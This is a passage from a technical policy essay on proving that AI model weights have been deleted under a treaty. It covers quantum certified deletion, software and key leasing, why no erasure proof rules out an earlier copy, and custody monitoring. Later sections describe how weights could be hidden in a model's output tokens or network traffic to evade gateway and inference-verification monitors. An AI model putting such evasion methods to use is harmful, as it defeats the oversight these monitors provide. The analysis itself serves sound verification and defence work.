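At 16 bits per parameter, the example model is 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Bartusek and Khurana's public-key scheme uses a separate group of qubits for each message bit, and larger groups make cheating harder. With 128 qubits per bit, the model would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ qubits.

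Chung and colleagues later removed most of this overhead by encoding the message as a whole. Their main theorem uses equal numbers of message and check positions, which requires about three qubits per message bit. They explain that making the check positions a small share of the total would bring this close to one qubit per bit. A version for leasing software uses coset states, in which many qubits are entangled with one another, and requires about four qubits per bit.

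| Scheme | Qubits per bit | Model at 16 bits per parameter | Model at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate group for each bit | 128 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Coset states | 4 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Whole message, equal numbers of positions | 3 | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Whole message, few check positions | 1.1 (assumed) | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 4.4 × 10¹² |

The more compact schemes need better equipment. They store numbers modulo a prime instead of single bits, and each number takes up a group of qubits. To delete the message, Bob has to apply the quantum Fourier transform, a joint operation on the qubits in a group, to each group before measuring it. Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only single-qubit measurements, and for long messages it uses only slightly more than one qubit per bit. But its secret key is at least as long as the message, so Alice would have to protect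 more than 2 TB of key.

Even the smallest total is far beyond current hardware. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping 11,000 Atoms in a Tweezer Array Generated by a Single Metasurface*, used laser light to hold an average of 11,022 atoms in place, up from the previous record of 6,100. If every atom stored one qubit, the example model would need about 1.6 billion of these arrays. Wang and colleagues expect that better lasers could increase the number of atoms up to sixfold, but the model would still need hundreds of millions of arrays. They also did not show that they could store quantum information in the trapped atoms.

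Storage time is another limit. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review of the field, gives a coherence time of 12.6 seconds for caesium atoms, measured in the 6,100-atom array. Coherence time describes how quickly a qubit loses the information stored in the Hadamard basis. If the loss is exponential, after about three seconds the error rate in that basis passes 11%, the highest rate Hufnagel and colleagues could tolerate in their photon experiment with two states.

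A quantum machine can keep running without preserving the data it stores. A second review with the same main title, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), describes an array that kept more than 3,000 atoms in place for over two hours by continually replacing those it lost, but a new atom does not contain the old one's qubit. The longest coherence time in *Practical quantum tokens* (2026) is 18 hours, in a memory based on rare-earth elements. By the same calculation, that memory's errors would pass 11% after about four and a half hours. To store weights for years, Bob would need quantum error correction, which uses many physical qubits to protect each qubit of data.

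Alice would also have to send the 1.8 × 10¹³ qubits. This would take more than 500 years at the rate in Hufnagel and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 photons per second, and five hours at a billion photons per second.

### Putting only the key in quantum form

Alice could avoid storing the whole model in qubits by using hybrid encryption. She would encrypt the weights with an ordinary 256-bit key, send Bob the ciphertext on a drive, and encrypt only the key with a certified-deletion scheme. The number of qubits needed would then not depend on the size of the model. In the earlier example of Broadbent and Islam's scheme, a 256-bit message took 8,000 qubits, fewer than the number of atoms in the largest array.

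Storing only the key in qubits would weaken the guarantee. After Bob deleted the key, he would still have the ciphertext, which contains enough information to determine the weights. A quantum computer would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to search for a 256-bit key, which is far out of reach, but the weights would stay secret only as long as nobody found a better attack on the cipher. If the weights themselves were in the qubits, a valid certificate would mean that Bob no longer had the information needed to recover them.

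Dey and Safavi-Naini (2026), in *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model*, do the opposite, putting the data in quantum form and sending the part that establishes the key as ordinary bits. They do this to avoid the assumptions behind public-key encryption rather than to save qubits. Alice and Bob start with related random strings, from which they derive a shared key for each message.

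One of their constructions uses this key in Broadbent and Islam's scheme, so the key must be at least as long as the message. The other needs only a short key and an ordinary cipher such as AES, but it encrypts each message bit separately. At 128 qubits per bit, the example model would again need 2 × 10¹⁵ qubits.

Dey and Safavi-Naini describe reading and deleting as mutually exclusive choices for Bob. The choices exclude each other only if Alice withholds the decryption key until she receives the certificate.

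### Reading before deleting

Bob normally has to decrypt a model's weights before he can run it, because the processor needs them as ordinary numbers. If he has the key before he deletes the ciphertext, he can read the message and still produce a valid certificate, as in the eight-qubit example. In a footnote, Broadbent and Islam point to a more general method. It works for any scheme that decrypts reliably:

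1. Bob runs the decryption as a reversible quantum computation, which writes the message into spare qubits.
2. He copies the message to an ordinary drive. The spare qubits contain one definite message, so reading them disturbs nothing.
3. He runs the computation backwards, which restores the original ciphertext.
4. He deletes the ciphertext as instructed and sends Alice the certificate.

A better certificate would not prevent this, because after step 3 Bob has exactly the same ciphertext as an honest recipient. He could run the model for a year, keep all 2 TB of weights on a drive and still pass the check.

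Under a treaty, the prover has usually trained the model itself. It had the weights as ordinary numbers throughout training, so it could copy them without decrypting anything.

The roles in the protocol don't fit this situation either. Alice prepares the ciphertext and knows the message, while Bob starts out knowing neither the message nor the bases. If the verifier took Alice's role, the prover would have to show it the weights. If the prover prepared the qubits, it would know all the bases and bits, and could write a correct certificate without measuring anything. If the verifier instead sent a random key in quantum form for the prover to encrypt the weights with, the prover would have to read the key to use it, and could then keep a copy.

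Cryptographers have developed several ways for a recipient to use encrypted data, a program or a key and later prove they gave it up. In each case, the supplier can keep the original.

| Method | What the recipient can do before deletion | What it can no longer do afterwards | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption with certified deletion | Compute on encrypted weights | Recover the weights, even with the key | Standard learning with errors (LWE) |
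| Secure software leasing, weaker form | Run the program | Run it on the prescribed platform | LWE, for some special programs |
| Software with certified deletion | Run the program | Run it on any platform, for certain programs | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Secure key leasing | Use the key, for example to decrypt files | Decrypt new files | Secure public-key encryption |

### Computing on encrypted weights

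Broadbent and Islam suggested combining certified deletion with homomorphic encryption so that a recipient could make some use of the data before deleting it. Poremba proposed such a scheme in *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022). *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) notes that Bartusek and Khurana's more general method also covers homomorphic encryption.

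For a language model, the developer would encrypt the weights and send them to the recipient. The recipient would run the model without decrypting the weights and get an encrypted answer. The developer, or someone else with the key, would have to decrypt each answer, because a recipient with the key could also decrypt the weights.

The key holder could therefore at any time stop the recipient from using the model by refusing to decrypt its answers. Ordinary homomorphic encryption gives the key holder the same control without any qubits. Certified deletion adds protection in case the key leaks later or someone breaks the encryption. The recipient would keep any answers it had already received.

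Chung and colleagues cite later work on blind delegation, in which a client has a server compute on data hidden from the server. That work also deals with servers that cheat during the computation, which Bartusek and Khurana's guarantee does not cover.

The recipient would need a quantum computer that could hold trillions of qubits and do the model's arithmetic on them without disturbing them. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters performs about two trillion multiplications and additions for each token (a word or part of a word), and homomorphic encryption would turn each of these into a much longer calculation. For comparison, the quantum computer Helios, which *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) describes as unusually accurate, has 98 qubits.

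### Leasing software

In secure software leasing, the lessor encodes a program in a quantum state, and the lessee can run it and read the results without help before returning or deleting it. Ananth and La Placa introduced the idea and gave a construction for some evasive functions, meaning functions for which it is hard to find any accepted input. A program that checks a long password is an example. A language model is different because it gives a useful answer to almost any prompt.

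The original security definition also has a large gap. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2025) explains that the definition protects the lessor only if the lessee runs its pirated copy on the platform the lessor prescribed. A lessee might still be able to run the program on a different platform after deleting the quantum state. A government that had secretly kept a model would have no reason to use the prescribed platform.

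In 2024, Bartusek and others published a stronger version, software with certified deletion, which allows for a lessee that runs its copy however it likes. According to *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it covers pairs of programs for which it is hard to find an input that gives different results. This condition does not obviously fit a language model either, because a working model and a disabled one give different answers to nearly every prompt.

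The stronger version also relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of equal size do the same thing, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) notes that constructions based on it are generally inefficient. Even a little extra computation per parameter would add up quickly for a program with a trillion parameters. Cryptographers also don't yet know how to build a form of this obfuscation that resists quantum computers from well-studied assumptions.

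A program cannot be leased securely if a user can work out its function from its outputs, because the user can rebuild the program after returning it. Ananth and La Placa proved that secure leasing is also impossible for some functions that users cannot learn this way. The theory does not establish whether a language model can be leased securely. Developers often train one model on another's answers, which can reproduce some of the original model's abilities without its weights. A lessee could do the same before the lease ended.

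### Leasing keys

Secure key leasing has made more progress because it protects only a cryptographic key, which is much smaller than a model. The key is in quantum form, while the files it decrypts are ordinary ones. Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa's scheme for leasing a decryption key works as follows:

1. **Making the key.** The lessor prepares a BB84 state with many positions and generates two ordinary decryption keys for each position. If the qubit at a position is in the computational basis, the lessor attaches the key that matches its bit. If the qubit is in the Hadamard basis, the lessor puts the position in a superposition of both keys.
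2. **Encrypting.** The sender assigns one message bit to each position and encrypts it twice, so that either of the two keys can decrypt it.
3. **Decrypting.** The lessee applies the quantum key to both ciphertexts. Either key gives the same bit, so reading it hardly disturbs the superposition, and the lessee can use the quantum key repeatedly.
4. **Deleting.** The lessee measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis, which destroys the decryption keys, and sends the lessor the results. The lessor checks them at the Hadamard positions.

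After a valid deletion, the lessee cannot decrypt any new file, even if the sender still uses the old public key. But deletion does not affect files the lessee has already decrypted. If the lessor had sent a model's weights, the lessee could keep a decrypted copy and still return the key honestly. The lease would only prevent the lessee from reading later updates to the model.

The number of qubits does not depend on the model's size. With 256 positions and decryption keys stored as 256-bit seeds, the leased key would take 256 × 257, or about 66,000, qubits. But the lessee has to run the decryption program on these qubits in superposition, which requires a quantum computer, not just a device that measures one qubit at a time.

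In the scheme by Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, the lessor needs no quantum equipment. Under the LWE assumption, the lessor sends only ordinary messages and the lessee prepares the quantum key. This would suit a verifier with no quantum laboratory, although the lessee would need a more capable machine. Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, note that the calculations this approach requires would be hard to carry out precisely in current experiments.

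Noise is also a problem, because a strict check could reject an honest lessee whose qubits picked up a few errors. But tolerating errors can help a cheater. In an example from Xu and Takeuchi, the sender encrypts the same bit at every position and the lessor accepts one wrong result. The lessee can keep the key at one position, guess the result there, and honestly delete the keys at the others. It always passes the check and can still decrypt every later message. Xu and Takeuchi prevent this by choosing the error-correcting code and the error limit together. Their method changes only the ordinary data processing, so it needs no extra qubits.

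A lessor might try to protect a whole program by making it depend on a leased key. Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu suggest doing this for trial versions of video games by tying the game's functions to the key. They say its security could at least be argued heuristically, which is weaker than a proof. They also construct schemes that remain secure when users combine several leased keys. But a lessee that could read a language model's weights could write its own program to run them without the key.

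### A backup that the recipient cannot read

Quantum certified deletion suits a model delivered in encrypted form to a recipient that has never had the weights as ordinary data. For example, a developer could store an encrypted backup with a custodian in another country and keep the decryption key. Dey and Safavi-Naini describe a similar arrangement in the cloud and attribute the power of certified deletion to separating the ciphertext from the key.

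The developer would then take Alice's role in the protocol, preparing the qubits, and the custodian would take Bob's, storing them without being able to read them. If the developer later agreed to retire the model, it would ask the custodian to delete the backup and send a certificate. With a publicly verifiable scheme, the other party to the agreement could check the certificate too. After deletion, the custodian could not recover the weights from the backup even if it later obtained the key.

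The certificate would cover only the custodian's backup. The developer would still have the original weights, so the other party would need separate evidence that the developer had deleted them. The other party would also have to make sure that the developer had not given the custodian the key, or a second copy of the weights, before the deletion.

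## Why no proof of erasure rules out an earlier copy

In the example of the foreign custodian, the developer still had the original weights even though the certificate was perfect. Drive destruction, memory wipes and attestation can't rule out an earlier copy either, and a short argument shows that no protocol could.

### Two provers with identical devices

Suppose two provers have servers that contain the same data, including a model's weights. The first has no other copy of the weights. The second copied them to a drive last month and keeps it offline at another site. A verifier runs the same erasure protocol with each prover, and both follow every instruction.

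The verifier can judge only by what it receives during the check, such as messages, reply times, instrument readings and the hardware it inspects. All of this depends on the state of the devices and on the verifier's own random choices. The devices start in the same state, and the drive in the safe does nothing. Any given set of results is therefore equally likely with either prover, which means that

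P(accept | no other copy) = P(accept | earlier copy).

A usable protocol has to accept honest provers nearly every time. If it accepts them 99.9% of the time, it also accepts the prover with the hidden drive 99.9% of the time. This is true regardless of anyone's computing power, so more rounds, better clocks or stronger cryptography would make no difference.

A passed test should therefore leave the verifier's estimate of the risk where it was. Suppose the verifier thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a hidden copy. After a successful erasure, the chance is

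0.3 × 0.999 / (0.3 × 0.999 + 0.7 × 0.999) = 0.3.

Willingness to take the test is not a sign of good faith. A prover that wants to keep its model can cooperate fully if it has already stored a copy elsewhere, and only needs to cheat during the protocol, and risk getting caught, if it has no other copy.

The protocol does not deter this kind of cheating. A verifier that never accuses an honest prover will also never accuse one with a hidden drive, so the protocol's deterrence factor in Aumann and Lindell's sense is zero. A verifier that treated every failed test as proof of a hidden copy would accuse honest and dishonest provers equally often.

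Cryptographers usually treat this limit as obvious and mention it only in passing. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf write in *Proving Erasure* (2019) that a server holding ordinary data cannot prove it kept no backup, because copying ordinary data is undetectable. The European Union and California require companies to delete personal data on request, but Bartusek and Khurana conclude that cryptography cannot enforce these rules against a company determined to cheat. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett calls verifiable deletion of AI model weights "an unsolved problem".

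### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. The weights once existed in a form that an ordinary computer can copy.
2. The prover controlled them at some time before the verifier began watching.
3. Some storage lies outside the check.

Ordinary AI development satisfies all three conditions. As Barnett points out, developers train a large model by running many instances of its weights on different chips, and they save numerous checkpoints during training. The prover has usually made these copies long before anyone negotiates an agreement, and it can buy a drive that the verifier doesn't know about.

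The argument also simplifies by treating the two sets of devices as identical. Copying might leave a trace, such as a server log entry showing that someone plugged in a portable drive. But the prover runs the server and can edit the log, and none of the erasure schemes involves checking it. A memory wipe would also destroy the log, so a verifier that wants it should secure it before the wipe begins.

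Testimony is a larger exception, because the argument covers only evidence from the devices. An engineer who made the copy would remember doing so and could tell someone.

### Applying the argument to each kind of proof

When inspectors watch a prover destroy its drives, they see the same drives enter the furnace whether or not another copy of the weights exists. The prover could have kept that copy on a drive it left off the inventory.

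Memory filling is a useful test of the argument because its security theorem allows for a strong cheater. The theorem of Bursuc and colleagues assumes that the distant partner has unlimited storage, and it limits only what stays on the device. The partner can therefore keep a complete copy of the weights on its own drives without contradicting the theorem.

Their definition of erasure also requires only that the device use enough memory at some point during the protocol. Once the verifier has made its last request, the partner can send the weights back. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* describes proofs of secure erasure as a limited form of deletion that depends on an assumption about memory. To prove complete deletion this way, the verifier would need a limit on all the storage available to the prover, including drives the verifier has never seen.

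With attestation, the same program runs on the same chip and destroys the same key whether or not the prover copied the weights before giving them to the program. The chip signs the same statement in both cases, and the statement is true in both because it does not cover earlier copies.

Quantum certified deletion can make copying impossible, but only for the information in the qubits. In Broadbent and Islam's security game, the adversary chooses the message, so a scheme can be perfectly secure even though the adversary already has a copy of the message.

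The comparison with a locked safe likewise holds only if Bob never had the safe and the key at the same time. A prover that trained its own model had the weights before anyone encrypted them.

### How quickly the prover can make a copy

Copying the example model takes 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and about four and a half hours over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second. Filling a 2 TB drive at the 160 MiB per second that Amodo measured on its test drive would take a little over three hours, so an engineer could start the copy in the evening and take it home the same night.

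The copy can also be smaller than the original. Exact compression, which restores every bit, saves about 30%. Each 16-bit weight contains an exponent that gives its rough size. Most weights in a model use only a few exponents, so a program can give those shorter codes. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, cite a method that reduces 16 bits to about 11. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar saving with identical output. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, came within 0.01 to 0.1 bits of the theoretical limit for several number formats, so there is little room for improvement.

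Rounding the weights saves much more. Helcig and colleagues gave each layer of a model its own precision, because some layers tolerate rounding better than others. When the compressed model's benchmark scores only had to stay within the original's run-to-run variation, the best case needed 3.3 bits per parameter. A stricter standard, which required the two models' predictions to overlap so closely that they could choose the same token 99% of the time, took 5 to 6 bits.

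*Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested models compressed to 2 bits per parameter. The standard method of rounding each weight separately reduced question-answering scores to about 29%, no better than guessing. Replacing small groups of weights with entries from a table of typical groups, then briefly training the table to imitate the original model, produced scores of 63–68%, compared with 71–73% for the uncompressed models.

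Results were less consistent on tasks that required longer answers, such as reasoning and coding. A model with 3.8 billion parameters kept 51% of its original score, one with 8 billion kept 62%, and one with 30.5 billion kept all of it. Three models are too few to establish that larger models compress better.

The following table applies these rates to the example model:

| Version | Bits per parameter | Size | Link at 400 Gb/s | Link at 1 Gb/s | Drive at 160 MiB/s |
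|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 TB | 40 s | 4.4 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Exact compression | 11 | 1.4 TB | 28 s | 3.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Nearly identical predictions | 6 | 750 GB | 15 s | 1.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Same benchmark scores, best case | 3.3 | 413 GB | 8 s | 55 minutes | 41 minutes |
| About 90% of question-answering score | 2 | 250 GB | 5 s | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, because the models in the two rounding studies were much smaller. But Unsloth already distributes a version of Kimi K3 at about 1.7 bits per parameter, so compressing a model of this size is possible. Sukthanker and colleagues note that a developer can typically compress a model with billions of parameters on a single GPU, using a small set of sample text.

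### Rebuilding the model from something else

A prover may not need to keep any version of the finished model. If it saved a checkpoint 95 days into a 100-day training run, it could delete everything produced after that checkpoint and redo the last five days.

Another option is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can also use distillation to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money needed to develop them independently. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

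At an assumed 10 KB each, a record of 16 million such exchanges would take up 160 GB, less than the example model at 2 bits per parameter. A prover could also distil its own model more easily than an outsider could. It could ask as many questions as it liked before the deletion date, without fake accounts, and save the model's full reasoning along with its answers.

Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a small model (3 billion parameters) on the written reasoning of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose from under 1% to 52–55%, whereas training on questions and correct answers alone gave 3%. On MATH, a harder set, training on the written reasoning gave 12–16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. A state would probably train a much larger model, so these figures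 don't show how much of a leading model's ability it could preserve.

The formal definition of deletion in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) requires a company to remove both the data and its effect on other stored data. A similar rule for AI models would cover distilled models and saved answers. The paper also notes that a company that has shared data with outsiders can no longer honour a request to delete it. A developer that has sent its weights to a cloud provider or a military partner would have the same problem.

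Finally, the prover could train the model again. The training program is small, and much of the data may be public text that nobody could reasonably ask the prover to destroy. Retraining is expensive at first but becomes cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model took 100,000 GPUs today, training an equally capable one in the same time two years later would take about 11,000 GPUs at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Restrictions on AI research might slow this decline.

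Retraining on thousands of GPUs would be hard to hide from a verifier that monitors large data centres. But a compressed copy in a drawer uses no computing power until someone runs it, so it is the more serious problem in the early years of an agreement.

### Can anyone prove that they don't know something?

Proving possession of a model's weights is easy. If the verifier had registered the weights in advance, it could ask for random parts of the file, and only someone with a copy could answer. The same test cannot prove that a prover has no copy, because a prover with a hidden copy can say that it no longer has the file.

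Cryptographers have nevertheless found a way to prove ignorance in some cases. In *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, Deshpande and Kalai (2018) define such proofs for problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions, called witnesses, are easy to check. The prover generates a random instance of a problem, along with a proof that she doesn't know its witness.

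Their construction works for problems with two properties. Random instances must be hard to solve, and solving random instances must be enough to solve any instance. The elliptic curves in Hao and colleagues' deletion receipts are believed to have both properties and provide a simplified illustration:

1. Everyone agrees on a random point *X*, chosen so that nobody knows the number *x* for which *X* = *x*·*G*.
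2. The prover picks a random number *r*, publishes *Y* = *X* + *r*·*G* and proves that she knows *r*.
3. If she also knew the number *y* for which *Y* = *y*·*G*, she could compute *x* = *y* − *r*. Finding *x* is infeasible, so she cannot know *y*.

The prover has shown that she doesn't know *y*, which she never knew. Deshpande and Kalai's definition covers instances that the prover generates along with the proof, and it relies on the witness being hard to find. But a developer retiring a model has already found the weights by training it.

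The developer could encrypt the weights with *Y* as the public key and prove that it cannot decrypt the result, which would be a provable form of key destruction. But the developer had the unencrypted weights when it started and could have copied them. Proofs of ignorance do not contradict the two-prover argument, because the prover never had the secret and so the argument's first two premises do not hold.

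### Recognising a copy

A hash or a watermark hidden in the weights can help a verifier identify a copy once somebody has found a suspicious file, but neither shows the verifier where to look. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf note that watermarks can reveal who leaked data only after the data surfaces.

Compressing a model also changes its hash, so more robust tests compare the models themselves. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) presents such a test for diffusion models, which are mainly used to generate images. The test is meant to recognise a stolen model even after the thief has trained it further, rounded its weights or removed some of them. A judge compares the suspect model with the original and with unrelated public models, using data that only the original's owner has.

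This kind of test would be awkward to use under a deletion agreement. The judge needs full access to the original model, so someone would have to keep a copy of the model that everyone had agreed to destroy. The prover would be the owner of the private data and would have a strong incentive to supply the wrong data. The test also does not cover models retrained from scratch.

The chance that someone would recognize the model could still deter some uses of a hidden copy. A company that sold access to the copy would risk exposure, especially if former users noticed the resemblance, but a ministry that ran it on its own machines for its own staff would face less risk.

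### Three ways to break a premise

The two-prover argument does not apply if one of its premises is false. A verifier could therefore try to make one false by ensuring that the weights never exist in a copyable form, starting to monitor every way out before the weights exist, or accounting for all the storage that could hold them.

The surest way to rule out an earlier copy is not to train the model. Barnett recommends this for models that could cause a catastrophe, largely because nobody can verify their deletion. If the parties want the model, they would have to keep its weights encrypted or divided between them from the first step of training.

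Bartusek and Khurana describe a way to divide a secret that allows certified deletion. Their scheme splits each bit between two parties, Bob and Charlie, so that neither can read it alone. Bob holds qubits, and Charlie holds ordinary data that includes the bases. If Bob deletes his share and produces a valid certificate before the two work together, they cannot recover the bit by working together later.

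Two rival states could in principle hold the shares of a model, but they would have to train and run it without combining the shares. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model may already take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, and computing on hidden data would multiply the work. Trusted hardware would be much faster, but the weights would exist in readable form inside the chips, and an attacker might extract them through side channels such as power consumption. Barnett expects this to be much easier for a developer than for an outsider, because the developer owns the hardware.

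Storing the weights in qubits can reveal some earlier copying. In the protocol of Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, a user hides trap qubits at random positions in a message before sending it to a server. If the server reads the message, it disturbs the traps it touches. With 1,000 traps, a server that read everything would almost never produce a valid certificate, and one that read 1% of the qubits would pass about 0.7% of the time. A server that read a single bit would almost always pass. The certificate covers only what happened to the qubits after the user sent them.

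Monitoring what leaves a data centre is more realistic with current technology. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring the site closely. They propose this as a way to monitor how a model is used, but the same measures could support a later claim of deletion.

The monitoring would have to start before training produced a checkpoint worth keeping, and continue without a break. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model can be sent over a 400-gigabit-per-second link in 10 seconds. If the fastest outbound link carried only 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take 67 minutes. Slower connections give the verifier more time to notice a transfer, but they do not stop anyone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the facility.

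It is too late to use either approach for most existing models, because their developers have kept the weights in ordinary files for months or years with no foreign verifier watching. For these models, the verifier would have to rely on the third approach, accounting for storage.

This looks hopeless if the prover is a state, because the verifier would have to find every drive that could hold 250 GB, including those in many ordinary laptops, and rule out storage in other countries. It would be easier if the prover were a small organisation that had kept all its equipment in one guarded building, but then the guards would also have been watching for anyone taking a copy out.

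A verifier could instead monitor the computers capable of running a hidden copy. Barnett warns that this is much harder than monitoring training, because a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

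## Evidence about copies made before the proof

An erasure procedure gives the same result whether or not an earlier copy exists, so a verifier needs other evidence. This could be records of where the weights have been since training began, reports from people who would know about a copy, or signs that someone is running one. Records are the strongest evidence, but the verifier has to start collecting them before the model exists.

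### Custody from the start of training

A custody record has to establish which files training produced, which machines held them and what left the building.

As soon as training produced a checkpoint, the developer would send the verifier a cryptographic commitment to it, such as a hash of the file combined with a secret random number. These commitments would fix the list of files to be destroyed. When the model was due for retirement, a secure facility could check that the files about to be destroyed matched the list.

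A dishonest developer could commit to worthless files and leave the real ones off the list. Cankaya's example rule therefore also covers the data used between checkpoints. A checker could use that data to repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether the result matches the next. But every copy of a file has the same hash, so commitments can't show how many copies exist and have to be combined with control over the machines and the routes by which data can leave.

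Scher and Thiergart consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but they warn that the chips may not be secure enough. They also mention a more speculative idea, in which one layer of the model stays in a monitored data centre and every answer has to pass through it. A stolen copy of the other layers would be incomplete. The missing layer would have to be very hard to reproduce, because a developer with all the others could try to train a replacement.

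A simpler approach is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate one to five years of development. The security would have to stop insiders working for the country that runs the data centre, which is harder than keeping out foreign spies.

Much of the work of checking for earlier copies is physical. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves the facility, the devices they touch, the cables and the outer perimeter. The verifier's sensors would also check for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, and would send the verifier only an alarm. Baker and colleagues add tamper-evident cameras and inspections during construction to check for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) visits to nuclear sites. A hidden room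 in a data centre could hold a storage server with a copy of the weights.

### Tapping the lines to the outside

Guards can stop someone from carrying out a drive, but they can't see what travels through an optical fibre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device for this purpose, the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on every line between the data centre and the outside world, usually just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption from incoming traffic. It handles outgoing data as follows:

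1. **Cleaning the headers.** Each network packet has a header, and the sender can choose some of its fields freely, such as port numbers. A cheater could hide data there, so the device overwrites these fields with random values. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. **Fixing the timing.** The device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which stops a cheater from sending a message through the gaps between them.
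3. **Hashing the contents.** A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover stores the contents. A passive splitter gives the prover a copy of everything on the verifier's line, so it can confirm that no other data leaks out.
4. **Auditing.** The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work explains them.

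If 0.1% of the prover's records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the volume of traffic.

A prover that sent the weights openly would risk an audit of data that no declared task could explain, so it would do better to hide the weights in legitimate traffic. The paper estimates how much data a prover could still hide in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. The last column applies those estimates to the example model at 4 bits per parameter.

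| Where the prover hides data | Estimated capacity | Time to send 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the model's answers | 40 million bits per second | 28 hours |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 1,900 bits per second | 67 years |
| Timing of faked hardware failures | 1,250 bits per day | 9 million years |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more information than the number of packets. To prevent this, the device would also have to impose a fixed order and a fixed number of packets per connection.

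The design has not been tested in hardware, and a software simulation handled only about 39 million bits per second, far less than a data centre's outside lines carry. The design also relies on guards to ensure there is no other way out. The paper describes undeclared computers as "fully outside of the scope" of the work. If a prover trained the model in an undeclared second data centre, the weights would not pass through the device.

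### Weights hidden in the model's answers

The largest leak in the table is the text the model sends to users. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study this leak and a way to reduce it. In a shorter post, Rinberg and colleagues explain that Anthropic already limits uploads from its systems, because weights take up far more space than ordinary text. But servers that run language models now produce around 1 TB of tokens a day, and a company can't block that output without cutting off its customers.

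A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server then picks one at random. Someone who controls the server could instead pick tokens that spell out a hidden message in an answer that still reads normally, for example by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1.

The defence relies on the server's random choices coming from a seed. Anyone who has the seed and the model can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same tokens. In the proposed system, a secure log records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate server repeats a random sample of the work and flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to produce with that seed. Some tokens can differ because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can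 hide data only in these near ties.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's theoretical capacity, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. For a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic a day, the time would rise from about one day to more than 200 days. The paper gives the limit on the false alarm rate as 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can reduce the slowdown to about 100 times.

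The table's 28-hour estimate already includes this defence. The leak per token is about the same in both estimates, but 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each would generate more than 70 TB of tokens a day. A verifier could slow the leak by limiting how many GPUs serve the model. Another option is to remove the rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* notes that DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

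Rinberg and colleagues designed their system to protect a company from an intruder on its servers. They assume that the log and the checking server can be trusted, and that nobody steals a drive or uses a side channel such as timing. Under a treaty, the company itself is the suspect, so the verifier would have to ensure all of these conditions independently.

### Models that already exist

Developers trained today's leading models without a custody record shared between rivals. A company may have kept its own access logs and file hashes, but a foreign verifier has no independent record to check them against.

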